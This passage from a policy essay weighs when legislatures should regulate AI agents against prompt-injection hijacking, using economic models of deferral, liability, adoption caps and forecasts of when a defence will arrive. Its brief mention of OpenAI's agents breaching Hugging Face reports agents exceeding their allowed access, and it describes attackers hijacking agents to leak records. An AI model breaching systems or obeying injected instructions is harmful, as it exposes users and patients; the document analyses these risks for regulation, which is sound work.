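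A rule may also change the market in ways that repeal would not reverse. Large developers can spread the cost of testing over many customers, but a small firm may have to close or sell to a competitor. Repeal would let new firms enter but wouldn't bring back the old ones, and the surviving firms might prefer to keep the rule. The legislature could reduce this risk by exempting small firms or paying for their tests, provided their agents are not the ones most exposed to attack.

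Some developers may move abroad. A company can fairly easily change where it launches a product, but a research team that has settled in another country may stay there. If a relocated developer can still sell to customers at home, the public faces the same risk, but the regulator has less access to the company. A rule that applies to every agent sold in the country, wherever its developer is based, gives companies less reason to leave.

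### How often legislatures loosen safety rules

People who argue for waiting often say that rules are hard to change once adopted. Winter and Bullock say that regulatory regimes are stickier than people expect, so changing course can be difficult and costly. In his 1998 paper, Pindyck says major environmental rules are unlikely to be revised often because consensus is so hard to reach, but he also calls it extreme to assume that governments could never revise them. Sims, in *Opposing Irreversibilities and Tipping Point Uncertainty*, treats political inflexibility, like sunk costs, as a reason for weaker environmental policy. These are judgements about how politics works, and a legislature would learn more from a count of how many safety rules were later repealed or loosened, and how soon.

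Governments do sometimes repeal or delay safety rules. By 1975 almost every US state required all motorcyclists to wear helmets. In 1976 Congress removed the financial penalty for states without such a law, and about half the states repealed or weakened theirs within a few years. Congress abandoned the national 55-mile-an-hour speed limit in 1995, after two decades. The European Union postponed parts of its AI Act before they began to apply.

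We can infer little from these cases about the overall rate of repeal, since people tend to remember rules that caused political fights. Helmet laws and speed limits also irritated millions of voters. Most people would not notice a testing duty on AI developers, which might protect it from repeal, but the developers would have more money and a stronger motive to fight it than most motorcyclists did.

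Whether a rule has been formally repealed is also an imperfect measure of its burden. Winter and Bullock give the example of the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, which the personal computer made mostly obsolete almost at once. The Act has not been repealed, but it imposes little burden because few products fall under it. An obsolete rule is a greater burden when it still requires regular work.

In the worked example, with a 10% chance of being too late and a loss of 300, acting now is no longer better than waiting once the rule stays in force about 1.3 periods longer than it is needed. If the legislature has the same chance of repealing an unnecessary rule in every period, that chance must be at least 44% for acting now to remain the better choice. This is hard to achieve if a period is a year, and easier if it is a decade. With an expiry date, the rule can end soon enough without a vote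 to repeal it.

### Size and substitutes

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) that almost any loss is irreversible in some sense, because time runs in only one direction. An engineer who spends an afternoon filling in a compliance form will never get that afternoon back, but this would be a poor reason to reject a safety rule. Judging how much an irreversible loss matters therefore also requires knowing how large it is and whether anything could replace what was lost.

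A loss can be much smaller when what was lost can be replaced. If a hijacked agent leaks a customer's card number, the bank can issue a new card, and the loss is roughly the cost of replacing it and refunding any fraud. The legislature should count the leak at that cost, but it should count the leak of a patient's psychiatric history in full because nothing can replace that history.

Some losses can't meaningfully be given a replacement cost. In *Climate change uncertainty, irreversibility and the precautionary principle*, Aldred (2012) argues that the option-value argument misrepresents irreversibility. Aldred interprets irreversibility as incommensurability, meaning that no common scale measures the loss against what people would gain in exchange. Many people would say human extinction is such a loss, and some would say the same of a single death.

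A legislature that can't put a figure on D can still work out how large D would have to be to justify acting now. In the worked example, if there is a 10% chance of being too late, acting now is better whenever D is more than about 181, or 30 times the ordinary harm in one period. If the chance is 1%, D has to be more than about 1,681, or 280 times the ordinary harm. Most people would consider a permanent loss of control over AI worse than 280 periods of hijacked agents, even if they refused to put a number on it. The debate would then be about whether the chance is as high as 1% and whether the rule would reduce it.

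### Setting L and D

The answers about recall, dependence and later opposition determine L, because each describes a way the legislature could be too late. The answer about repair, together with size and substitutes, determines D. H already includes permanent harm that occurs during the deferral, so counting it again in D would exaggerate the case for acting.

Suppose advisers estimate a 2% chance that nobody can recall the agents, a 5% chance that hospitals can't stop depending on them and a 4% chance that customers and developers block the rule. If these problems are independent, the chance that at least one of them occurs is

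L = 1 − 0.98 × 0.95 × 0.96 ≈ 10.6%

But the three problems are probably related, since a hospital that can't work without an agent is also likely to lobby against a rule that would remove it. If the two smaller problems arise only when the largest one does, L is just 5%. With D at 300, the limit of 5.8% lies between that figure and the one for independent problems, so waiting is better if the problems overlap completely and acting now is better if they are independent. The advisers would need to explain how the problems are connected before the legislature could rely on their estimates.

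## Choosing how far to deploy while the danger is unknown

While it waits for the better defence, a legislature could partly limit the use of AI agents rather than impose the whole hijacking rule or nothing. It could let only some hospitals use agents, or let agents book appointments but not open medical records. Some useful work would go undone, but fewer patients would be exposed and fewer hospitals would come to depend on weakly defended agents.

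In the worked example, with a 10% chance of being too late and a loss of 300, acting now cost 15.2 and deferring cost 18.78. Suppose the legislature defers the rule but caps the use of agents at half the level it would otherwise reach, and the cap halves the ordinary harm to 3, gives up benefits worth 2 and costs 1 to enforce. If the cap also halves the chance of being too late, the total cost is 3 + 2 + 1 + 0.3 × (0.95 × 14 + 0.05 × 300) = 14.49, which is lower than either alternative. If the chance stays at 10%, the total is 18.78, the same as deferring without a cap. With these figures, the cap improves on simply deferring only if it lowers the chance of being too late.

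Economists have built several models of how tight such a limit should be and when to loosen it. Their recommendations differ mainly because they assume different things about how people find out that a technology is dangerous.

### Learning by waiting

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) imagine an economy with many sectors, such as schools, hospitals and banks. Each can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, which they call a disaster. If that happens, some of the sectors that have switched can't switch back. For example, schools that rely on language models may be unable to give them up even after it becomes clear that students are learning less.

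Nobody knows at the start whether a disaster is coming, but people learn by waiting. If one is coming, it has the same chance of happening in each year, given that it hasn't happened yet, so every quiet year is evidence that there won't be one. Similarly, someone waiting at a bus stop begins to suspect that the service has stopped when no bus comes.

Before any disaster, a sector should use the new technology only if

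αQ_N − Q_O > μλη[Q_O/(ρ − g_O) − (α − δ)Q_N/(ρ − g_N)]

- Q_O and Q_N are the qualities of the old and new technologies.
- α is how well the new technology suits the sector, which produces Q_O with the old technology and αQ_N with the new one.
- g_O and g_N are the yearly growth rates of the two qualities.
- ρ is the yearly rate at which people discount the future. It has to be higher than g_N.
- δ sets the harm after a disaster, which is δQ_N a year in a sector that uses the new technology.
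- μ is the current belief that a disaster will happen at some point.
- λ is the yearly rate at which the disaster arrives, if there is going to be one.
- η is the chance that the sector can't switch back.

The left-hand side is what the sector gains this year by switching. On the right, μλ is people's current estimate of the chance of a disaster in the coming year, and η is the chance of being stuck if it comes. The bracket is the loss to a stuck sector, which is everything the old technology would have produced from then on minus the new technology's output net of harm. Dividing by ρ − g converts a growing yearly amount into a present value. The condition applies when harm is at least as large as the new technology's output (δ ≥ α), so the second term adds to the loss.

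Suppose α = 1, Q_O = 1, Q_N = 1.5, ρ = 0.05, g_O = 0.01, g_N = 0.03, δ = 2, λ = 0.1 and η = 0.3. The gain from switching is 0.5 a year. The bracket is 1/0.04 + 1.5/0.02 = 100, so the expected loss is μ × 0.1 × 0.3 × 100 = 3μ. Switching is worthwhile when μ is below one sixth.

If people start by thinking a disaster is as likely as not, they have to wait for that belief to fall. This belief, μ, changes at the rate −λμ(1 − μ), so the odds of a disaster, μ/(1 − μ), shrink in proportion to e^(−λt). If the two qualities stay fixed, the odds take ln(5)/0.1, or about 16 years, to fall from 1 to 1/5. If the qualities grow as assumed, the new technology's lead widens and the wait is about 11 years.

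The answer changes if the sector can easily go back. With η = 0.05, the expected loss is 0.5μ, which is less than 0.5 unless a disaster is certain, so the sector should switch at once.

A legislature could therefore treat two sectors differently on the same evidence. A travel agency that can return to telephone bookings within a week could use agents now, while a hospital that would have to rehire its night staff should wait. In each sector, η has much the same role as the dependence component of L, the chance that the legislature is too late.

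Firms left to themselves would switch too early because they bear only part of the harm. In the example, a firm that bears half the harm faces an expected loss of 0.75μ, so it switches immediately even though society would want it to wait for years. A tax on using the new technology could correct this. It would start at 1.125 a year, three-quarters of the new technology's output, and fall to 0.375 by the time the believed probability of disaster reached one sixth.

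Setting the right tax for each sector requires detailed knowledge of the harm in each. A single tax for all sectors requires less information, but it can't change the order in which they adopt the technology. That is a serious weakness when the most harmful uses are also very profitable, which Acemoglu and Lensman think might be true of AI-made disinformation for social media companies. They propose a "regulatory sandbox" instead, in which sectors with little potential for harm freely choose whether to use the technology and the others may not use it until a set date. They prove that some policy of this kind is better than no regulation, though the regulator must still know roughly which sectors belong in each group.

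### Why faster progress can call for slower adoption

In this model, faster improvement in a technology can be a reason to hold it back for longer, although people often argue that a rapidly improving technology is too valuable to hold back. If g_N rises from 3% to 4% in the example, the bracket grows from 100 to 175, and the belief in disaster has to fall below about 9.5% before switching is worthwhile. The wait rises from about 11 years to more than 15, even allowing for the new technology's faster improvement.

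One reason is that harm grows with capability, so a sector stuck with a faster-growing technology suffers more. The other is that more of a fast-growing technology's value lies in the distant future, so a short delay gives up only a small part of it. As g_N approaches the discount rate, the best level of adoption falls to zero.

Acemoglu and Lensman also estimate that a gradual rollout across a whole economy should reach full adoption in about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6% a year, and in almost 60 if it grows by 3.8%. They assume a 20% initial chance of disaster, a 50% chance that a sector is stuck, and harm of one to five times a sector's output. They got the 20% by doubling the median answer in a survey of AI experts about existential risk, and they acknowledge huge uncertainty about all the parameters. They also assume the old and new technologies start out equally good,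 so there is little to gain from switching in the early years. The finding that faster growth calls for slower adoption is more useful than the specific number of years.

Whether faster growth should speed up or slow down adoption depends on the size of the harm. The 2024 version of Acemoglu and Lensman's paper adds that faster growth justifies faster adoption in sectors where the harm is smaller than the technology's output. But if nobody knows how large the harm would be, any chance that it is large justifies a longer delay, even when the average estimate is small.

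A year without reported problems with AI is reassuring only if somebody would have noticed a problem, and it is mostly evidence about the agents in use that year. Acemoglu and Lensman treat the danger as one fixed fact that people gradually uncover, but a new generation of agents might bring a danger that the old ones didn't have. People's estimate of the chance of disaster would then jump back up with each major release.

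### Learning by use

In the model above, people learn at the same speed whether every hospital uses the technology or none does. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning" and examines the opposite case, in which harm shows up only when people use the technology. If the technology is harmful, the chance of discovering this in the first period equals the level of adoption, which ranges from zero to one, so adopting it everywhere shows for certain whether it is harmful.

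Suppose that in each of two periods, full adoption brings a benefit of 1 and, if the technology is harmful, a harm of 3. People put the chance that it is harmful at 35%, and they don't discount the future. If they had no prospect of learning whether it is harmful, they would refuse it, because the expected harm of 1.05 per period is slightly more than the benefit.

If people can learn whether the technology is safe only by using it, they should adopt it everywhere, provided they can stop if it proves dangerous. They lose 0.05 on average in the first period and find out whether it is safe. There is a 65% chance that it is, in which case they gain 1 in the second period, so the plan is worth 0.60 overall. Acemoglu and Lensman favor delay because it gives people time to learn about the danger, but here the need to learn favors fast adoption, since people learn nothing by waiting.

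If people can't stop, full adoption means a 35% chance of a further net loss of 2, and the plan is worth −0.10. The best choice is then to adopt the technology at about 46% of its full level. This is worth about 0.10, because it gives people a fair chance of discovering the harm while limiting how much of it they are stuck with.

A much smaller trial may be enough in practice. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, allow the chance of learning to rise steeply with the first few users. If it rises with the square root of the share of people using the system, for example, a trial with 4% of people has a 20% chance of producing useful information, compared with 4% in Gans's model. They recommend that the regulator either permit a release or first require a limited trial and use its results to decide whether to allow a wider release. Britain's Financial Conduct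 Authority introduced such trials in finance in 2015, and more than 50 regulators now use them. Guerreiro and colleagues also cite Project Glasswing, in which the AI developer Anthropic restricted the release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026 to learn about the risks.

The competition that tested 13 models showed, without putting any patients at risk, that attackers can hijack agents. But laboratory tests can't show how many criminals will attack hospitals, whether nurses will notice when an agent misbehaves, or how quickly a hospital can return to its old system. Gans similarly suggests that such tests can identify a system's direct effects but not how people change their behaviour once it is widespread. A legislature can therefore require laboratory tests before any hospital uses an agent, and use a small trial to learn the rest.

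### Liability instead of a ban

If only use reveals harm, a ban prevents people from learning whether the ban was necessary. In *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (2024, revised January 2025), Gans compares bans with a tax and with liability, which makes firms pay for harm after it occurs. He imagines two rival designs of a technology, either of which scientists could improve. Experience has shown that design A is harmful, but nobody yet knows whether design B is.

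Suppose design A currently produces 1 and does harm of 1.5, while an improved version would produce 2 and still do harm of 1.5. A ban on using A rightly stops the current version, but it also removes any reason to develop the improved one, which would be worth having. A ban on research is even worse, because firms keep using the current version. A tax of 1.5 keeps the current version off the market but allows the improved one.

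Liability has a further advantage over the tax because it also affects firms using B. Gans assumes that a regulator can tax only harm it has already established, so these firms pay no tax. But a firm that expects to be liable has to consider today that B might be harmful.

For example, suppose that B produces 1 and has a 20% chance of doing harm of 1.5. Suppose also that firms range evenly from those that only A suits to those that only B suits, and that a design produces less and does less harm in a firm it suits less. Once the improved version of A is available, about 42% of firms should choose it. Under the tax only 33% do, because B looks cheaper than it is. Under liability 38% do, which is still too few because Gans assumes that firms can't pay out more than the technology earned, so B's users could never pay for all of the harm.

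He concludes that liability is always at least as good as the tax, the tax at least as good as a ban on use, and a ban on use better than a ban on research. This ranking depends on the limits he assumes on what a regulator can do. A regulator that could tax expected harm without waiting for proof could achieve the best possible outcome under some technical assumptions.

### Where liability fails

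The ranking also depends on harm staying the same as the technology improves. That is doubtful for AI agents, since a hijacked agent that can move money does more damage than one that can only draft emails. If harm grows in proportion to capability, as Acemoglu and Lensman assume, a design that does more harm than good will continue to do so however capable it becomes. The hope of a better version is then a reason to keep it on the market only if the improvement is in its resistance to attack.

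Gans accepts that the case for a ban is stronger when the harm is too great for even an improved technology to justify. Compensation also can't undo permanent harm, such as the leak of a psychiatric history.

Firms that can't pay for the harm they cause are a bigger problem than the example suggests. Suppose a company with assets of 10 is about to release an agent with a 10% chance of causing harm of 300. The expected harm is 30, but the company can lose no more than 10, so it expects to pay only 1. Compulsory insurance might help if insurers were willing to sell it, but Guerreiro and colleagues note that major insurers have recently tried to exclude AI-related liabilities from corporate policies.

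Even a company that can pay for harm may think it is unlikely to have to. If it thinks the chance of harm is 1%, it will expect to pay 3 instead of 30. Guerreiro and colleagues show that taxes on expected or actual harm don't produce the best outcome when developers disagree with the rest of society about the risk and the regulator can't observe the developers' beliefs. Liability has the same weakness because it is in effect a charge on actual harm. A compulsory trial avoids the problem because the regulator acts on the results and doesn't need to know what the developer expected.

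Finally, courts may struggle to decide which of the firms behind a failure should pay. Liability could reasonably replace the hijacking rule for fraudulent payments, which banks can detect and firms can usually afford to refund. But it is a poor replacement when the loss is permanent or exceeds what the company is worth.

### A speed limit that changes with the evidence

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models people learning about a technology both by using it more widely and by letting time pass. Waiting can reveal things that wider use alone doesn't, such as a side effect that takes years to appear. In the model, a firm decides in each period how far to scale up the technology and can never scale it back down. The firm may know more than the regulator. It is also more willing to take risks than society is, because it receives an outsized share of the gains or bears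 too little of the harm.

One proposal is an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how far a firm may scale up in each period. The regulator sets the cap at the level it would choose if it controlled the technology itself, given only what it knows now. The firm pays nothing at or below that level and may not exceed it. For example, a regulator might allow AI agents in 10% of hospitals this year. If tests and incident reports are reassuring, it could raise the limit to 30% next year. Otherwise, it could keep the limit at 10%.

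Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that this policy has the best possible worst-case guarantee. Whatever the firm knows, and however much it likes risk, society does at least as well on average as it would if the regulator ran the technology directly. No other policy can guarantee more, because the firm might know nothing that the regulator doesn't, and then no system of taxes or payments could improve on the regulator's own best plan.

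It is harder to show that the speed limit always does at least this well. A firm that deploys up to the cap does exactly what the regulator would have done. If it stops short, it must have a reason, and because the firm is more willing to take risks than society is, that reason would justify stopping for society too. For instance, a developer that privately discovers a serious flaw might stop at 5% of hospitals, and the regulator benefits without knowing about the flaw. An ordinary tax doesn't guarantee this, because a firm that is willing enough to take risks will pay it and deploy too widely.

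The speed limit is also time-consistent, meaning the regulator never has a reason to abandon it later. The cap at each date is what the regulator would want at that date, given what it has learned. Other policies with the same guarantee are not time-consistent. For example, a regulator might promise payments to firms that scale up all the way to the cap, but would later want to cancel them because they encourage a firm with bad news to carry on. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that, when there are finitely many levels of technology, the speed limit is the only policy with both the guarantee and time-consistency.

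This result applies to a regulator that wants what is best for society. It doesn't show that the cap would survive lobbying by hospitals and developers that want it raised, or a new government with different aims. A legislature would still have to write into law who may raise the cap and on what evidence.

In an extension of the model, waiting also gives a dangerous technology time to become safe, for example through safety research or new institutions. Koh and Sanguanmoo assume that this is never more likely at a larger scale than at a smaller one. The regulator accounts for the possibility that the technology becomes safe when it calculates the cap, and both results still hold.

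In the hijacking example, this would mean that p, the chance that the fix arrives during the deferral, depends on how widely hospitals use agents. If the cap described earlier also raised p from 70% to 80%, the cost of deferring with a cap would fall from 14.49 to 11.66. But it is uncertain how much extra time helps safety research, and wider use might sometimes speed up a defence by showing engineers real attacks, in which case the cap could lower p.

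Koh and Sanguanmoo don't say how strict a speed limit on AI should be today. They wrote in June 2026 that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful models seemed premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and people had learned a great deal from them. The following month, OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face. A regulator with an adaptive speed limit would have had to decide whether the breach was a reason to keep the limit unchanged.

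### What a regulator would have to observe

| Model | How people learn about harm | Policy | What the regulator or court must observe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu and Lensman | By waiting | Taxes by sector, or a delay for the most harmful sectors | Likely harm in each sector and whether it can switch back |
| Gans | By use | Liability | Actual harm, who caused it and whether they can pay |
| Koh and Sanguanmoo | By waiting and by use | Adaptive speed limit | How widely firms use the technology, and public evidence about its dangers |

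Liability requires the least knowledge of harm before deployment and the most afterwards. Taxes by sector are the opposite, and few legislatures could estimate the harm in every sector well enough to set them. Delaying deployment in certain sectors is more realistic, since a legislature can often tell that hospitals have more to lose than travel agencies without estimating the losses in either.

A speed limit doesn't require the regulator to know what developers know or believe, but it does require a measure of scale. The regulator could count the hospitals that use an agent, the tasks they give it or the records it can open. These measures can give different results. One agent with access to a national database, for example, may be more dangerous than a hundred that only manage appointments. The regulator must also be able to enforce the limit, so for an open-weight model it has to set the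 limit before release.

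## Estimating whether the fix will come before the danger

The worked example assumed a 70% chance that a better defence against hijacking would arrive during the deferral. A real legislature has to estimate that chance, p, often from a date supplied by someone who wants the rule postponed. It also has to ask whether the danger might arrive first.

### Saying what would count as the fix

An estimate of p means little until people agree on what the fix must achieve, against whom, and how its developers will show that it works. The definition has to be more specific than "a much better defence". It might require that attackers who can see the whole conversation and try 1,000 times have less than a 1% chance of hijacking the agent, and that an independent team has confirmed this by attacking it. If the attempts are independent, each can have no more than about a 1 in 100,000 chance of success.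 In the public competition, 0.5% of attempts succeeded against the most resistant model, so the defence would have to be about 500 times better. The legislature might settle for a lower standard, but it should choose one before it hears any forecasts.

In *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, a study for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Mullins (2018) checked hundreds of old predictions and needed a standard lexicon to interpret them. For example, a 1964 study predicted "general immunizations" against viral and bacterial diseases by 2000, although vaccines against individual diseases had existed for decades. Mullins also separates a technology's existence from its use. Predicting that flying cars would exist by 2010 was correct, but predicting that they would be commonplace was not.

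### Three delays

A fix protects the public only after researchers invent it, testers verify it against attackers who know how it works, and developers and their customers deploy it. A developer who tells the legislature that a defence is a year away may be talking only about invention. Deployment can take the longest, as it did with SQL injection.

The legislature should ask for a separate estimate of each delay and add them up. If each of the three delays lasts a year on average, the mean wait for the hijacking defence is three years.

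### Turning a date into a probability

If T is the length of the deferral and m is the mean wait for the fix, the chance that the fix arrives in time is

p = 1 − exp(−T/m)

A fix with a mean wait of three years has a 49% chance of arriving within two years. If the true mean is six years, the chance is 28%. In the worked example, a 49% chance justifies waiting if the legislature can always act later, because waiting then requires only a 20% chance. It does not justify waiting if there is a 10% chance of being too late and a loss of 300. Waiting then requires a 79% chance, which means the mean wait must be less than about 1.3 years.

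Advisers should say whether "three years" is their mean estimate or the time by which they give the fix a 50% chance of arriving. The two differ under this formula because a few very long waits pull up the mean. If the fix has a 50% chance of arriving within three years, the mean wait is 4.3 years and the chance of it arriving within two years is only 37%.

The formula assumes a constant rate, meaning that if the fix hasn't arrived yet, its chance of arriving in the next month is the same however long people have waited. This describes reasonably well a discovery that any of several teams might make at any time. It describes poorly a fix that must pass through stages, since a defence that nobody has invented yet can't be in every hospital next week. If a fix needs three stages that each take a year on average, its chance of being finished within two years is 32%, while the formula gives 49%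 for the same three-year average. For long deferrals the formula gives too low a chance instead, such as 86% over six years when the staged fix has a 94% chance.

The rate can also change, for example if researchers use up the easy ideas or get more money. The formula holds only if a fix will eventually come, which David C doubts for prompt injection. A legislature that thinks there is a 60% chance that a full defence is possible should multiply the formula's result by 0.6, which reduces 49% to 29%.

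### The second clock

While researchers work on the fix, the danger may also be getting closer. Here the danger means whatever would make the rule come too late, such as hospitals' dependence on agents. If the fix arrives at a constant rate a and the danger at a constant rate b, and neither affects the other, the chance that the fix comes first is its share of the combined rate:

a/(a + b)

If the fix and the danger arrive independently, each at a constant rate, that rate is one divided by the mean wait. With mean waits of three years for the fix and two for the danger, the fix comes first 40% of the time. If AI doubles the speed of all research and both waits halve, the chance is still 40%. Faster research therefore improves the odds only if it speeds up fixes more than dangers.

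If the fix and the danger both arrive at twice the rate, a fixed deferral becomes riskier. The chance that the danger comes first and does so within two years rises from 49% to 58%, because it is less likely that neither has arrived when the deferral ends. Legislatures don't speed up just because laboratories do, so the deferral may not get shorter to match.

The danger could also arrive before the fix when both come during the deferral. The worked example ignored this by counting any fix in that period as arriving in time. Suppose the deferral lasts two years and the rates match the example's 70% chance of a fix and 10% chance of being too late. The chance that the danger comes first is then 5.9%, about twice the example's 3%. With a loss of 300, deferring costs about 27.4 instead of 18.78.

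The three delays make the fix less likely to come before the danger, because it has to get through all three stages first. Its overall chance is the product of its chances of getting through each stage before the danger arrives, given that it has reached that stage. With a mean of one year per stage and two years for the danger, that is 2/3 × 2/3 × 2/3, or about 30%.

| What AI speeds up | Invention (years) | Verification (years) | Deployment (years) | Danger (years) | Chance the fix comes first |
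|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 30% |
| Everything, twofold | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 30% |
| Invention only, twofold | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 36% |
| Invention and the danger, twofold | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 17% |
| Invention instant, the danger twofold | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 25% |

If AI halves the time until the danger arrives, the fix is less likely to come first than before, even if it is invented instantly, because testers and hospitals still take as long as they did. But the danger may also have slow stages. Hospitals have to buy agents before they can depend on them, and a more capable model doesn't necessarily make them buy faster.

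### Whether AI is speeding up fixes as much as dangers

The best public evidence on the speed of AI research is the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a METR team spent eleven weeks reviewing Anthropic's internal data and did about 15 staff interviews. The team concluded that, on clearly defined tasks, Anthropic's models were probably getting better at about double their rate between March 2024 and October 2025, but it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

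The main published measurement, a score that combines many benchmarks, had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave between 1.1 and 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. Outsiders can't fully check any of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

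METR measured how fast the models were becoming more capable, which helps estimate how soon the danger will come. It found much less about fixes. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety before METR reached a conclusion. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, evidently thinks safety work is behind. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that in September he urged the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up.

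There is a reasonable argument that AI could speed up fixes more than capabilities. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, points out that better models depend on computing power for training and experiments as well as on researchers' work, and AI assistance doesn't directly increase computing power. She estimates that AI must make researchers about ten times as fast for the overall pace of progress to double. By the same reasoning, a defence that engineers can build with little computing power might arrive much sooner than the overall doubling suggests. Cotra, who works at METR but not on the assessment, calls her estimate very uncertain.

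The argument is weaker where success is hard to check. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's November update to its tests of public models. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the models did worse on tasks that require judgement than on coding. When METR asked the models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

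A computer can score a defence against hijacking by counting successful attacks, so AI may well help engineers invent one. Scoring whether a model pursues what its developers intended is much harder. The useless evaluations suggest that AI may also be least helpful with verification, which requires designing a test that a clever attacker or a deceptive model can't get around. A legislature should therefore not apply METR's factor of two to the whole wait for a fix.

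### How accurate technology forecasts have been

Most evidence about technology forecasts covers periods longer than a two-year deferral. Mullins took predictions from 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000, all looking at least ten years ahead, and determined the outcomes of 435. A prediction counted as successful if the event occurred within 30% of the forecast period before or after the predicted date, so a ten-year forecast could be off by three years. By that standard, 47 of 128 technology forecasts (37%) succeeded.

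Forecasts that extended a numerical trend did best, succeeding in 38 of 80 cases. Forecasts based on expert opinion succeeded in only 10 of 61, but nearly all of those 61 came from the 1964 study, so the low figure may reflect that study more than experts in general. According to Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, the few systematic studies of this kind all have serious limitations.

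*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) found that experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, while quantitative methods were best at predicting when. A legislature could use both, asking security researchers whether a full defence is possible and estimating when it will arrive from how much successful attacks decline with each new generation of models.

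Forecasts about computing have been more accurate than most. *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002) reviewed 100 innovations that two futurists had called very likely in 1967. Fewer than half arrived by the end of the century, but about 80% of the forecasts about computers and communications were correct. Fye and colleagues also found forecasts about computers and robots more accurate than others, but could not explain why.

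Mullins found that forecasts were as likely to be too early as too late, and so did Fye and colleagues. So it would be wrong to add a few years to every technology forecast. But this finding can cover only events that eventually happened, because a fix that never arrives has no date to compare with the forecast.

### Correcting a promised date

People who promise to deliver something themselves are late much more consistently. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, attributes this both to honest over-optimism and to planners sometimes misrepresenting a project to get it approved. His remedy is reference-class forecasting, which replaces the planner's view of a project with the results of similar past projects.

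*Quantitative Cost and Schedule Risk Analysis of Nuclear Waste Storage* (2019), a study by the consultancy Oxford Global Projects, applies the method to a planned Swiss repository in three steps. The analysts first pooled data on 177 nuclear power stations and 23 waste stores, having found no statistically significant difference between their delays, although 23 is too few to rule out a modest one. They then compared each project's actual schedule with the one its planners gave when they decided to build. Half overran by more than 40%, and a fifth by more than 104%. Finally, they asked whether the Swiss project was riskier or safer than the others, accepting only hard evidence to avoid reintroducing optimism into the estimate.

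If AI defences ran late the way nuclear projects do, a fix promised for three years from now would have a 50% chance of arriving within 4.2 years and an 80% chance of arriving within 6.1. A fix promised for 18 months from now would have only a 30% chance of arriving within two years. Developers would have to promise delivery in about a year to reach the 79% chance that the hijacking bill needs when the legislature might act too late.

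None of the nuclear projects finished more than 15% early. On that record, a fix promised in three years has almost no chance of arriving within two, whereas the constant-rate formula gives a 49% chance. The nuclear record is a better guide for work that has a plan and a known list of tasks, and writing a technical standard is closer to that kind of work. Finding a cure for prompt injection is closer to making a discovery, for which the formula is more suitable.

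The method's weak point is the choice of reference class. Developing software differs from building power stations, so an industry lobbyist could fairly object to the comparison. But the nuclear data make the estimate too optimistic in one respect, because almost all of the projects were complete. The data leave out projects that planners abandoned, while a proposed AI defence may fail. A better class would be earlier fixes that developers promised for similar problems, including those that failed. The same analysts found that half of 216 nuclear projects went over budget by more than 67%, so a legislature should also correct the cost estimate for its regulator's own test laboratory.

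### Forecasts that underestimated AI

Recent forecasts of AI progress have often been too low. In March 2026, when the ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test made up of environments that people could solve, the leading models scored under 1%. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% on the standard set-up and 100% on one adapted to OpenAI's models. A forecast in March that such a system was years away would have been wrong. The two scores also show why success has to be defined before estimating when it will come, because the test is solved only on the adapted set-up.

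Specialists have also underestimated how much AI research would speed up. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration at Anthropic, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

These surprises give some support to people who expect a fix soon, particularly one that a computer can check. But all of them were about capabilities, so they are at least as good a reason to expect the danger sooner. If advisers expect the danger in four years and the fix in three, they will give the fix a 57% chance of coming first. If the danger is really two years away, the chance is 40%.

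### Who should make the estimate

A company that would have to comply with a rule benefits from each year of delay, whether or not the fix arrives, so it has a reason to predict that the fix will come early and the danger late. The fix's developers may have no stake in the rule, but predicting an early fix helps them attract funding and customers, and people who have chosen to work on a method tend to believe in it.

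Anthropic's published account of its own acceleration shows how much an outside check can add. In August the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version of the same document, where it called an overall figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

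Asking a company's staff is not enough either. Anthropic's February report relied partly on a survey of how employees used its models, but METR (2026) found in May that the survey gave little evidence of the overall risk, because the sample was small and because of the way Anthropic framed the questions. In October, employees estimated in informal polls that AI made them about 12 times faster at their own work. Cotra's reasoning suggests that this may be compatible with only a doubling of overall progress, but a legislator who heard only the 12-fold estimate could easily mistake it for the overall speedup.

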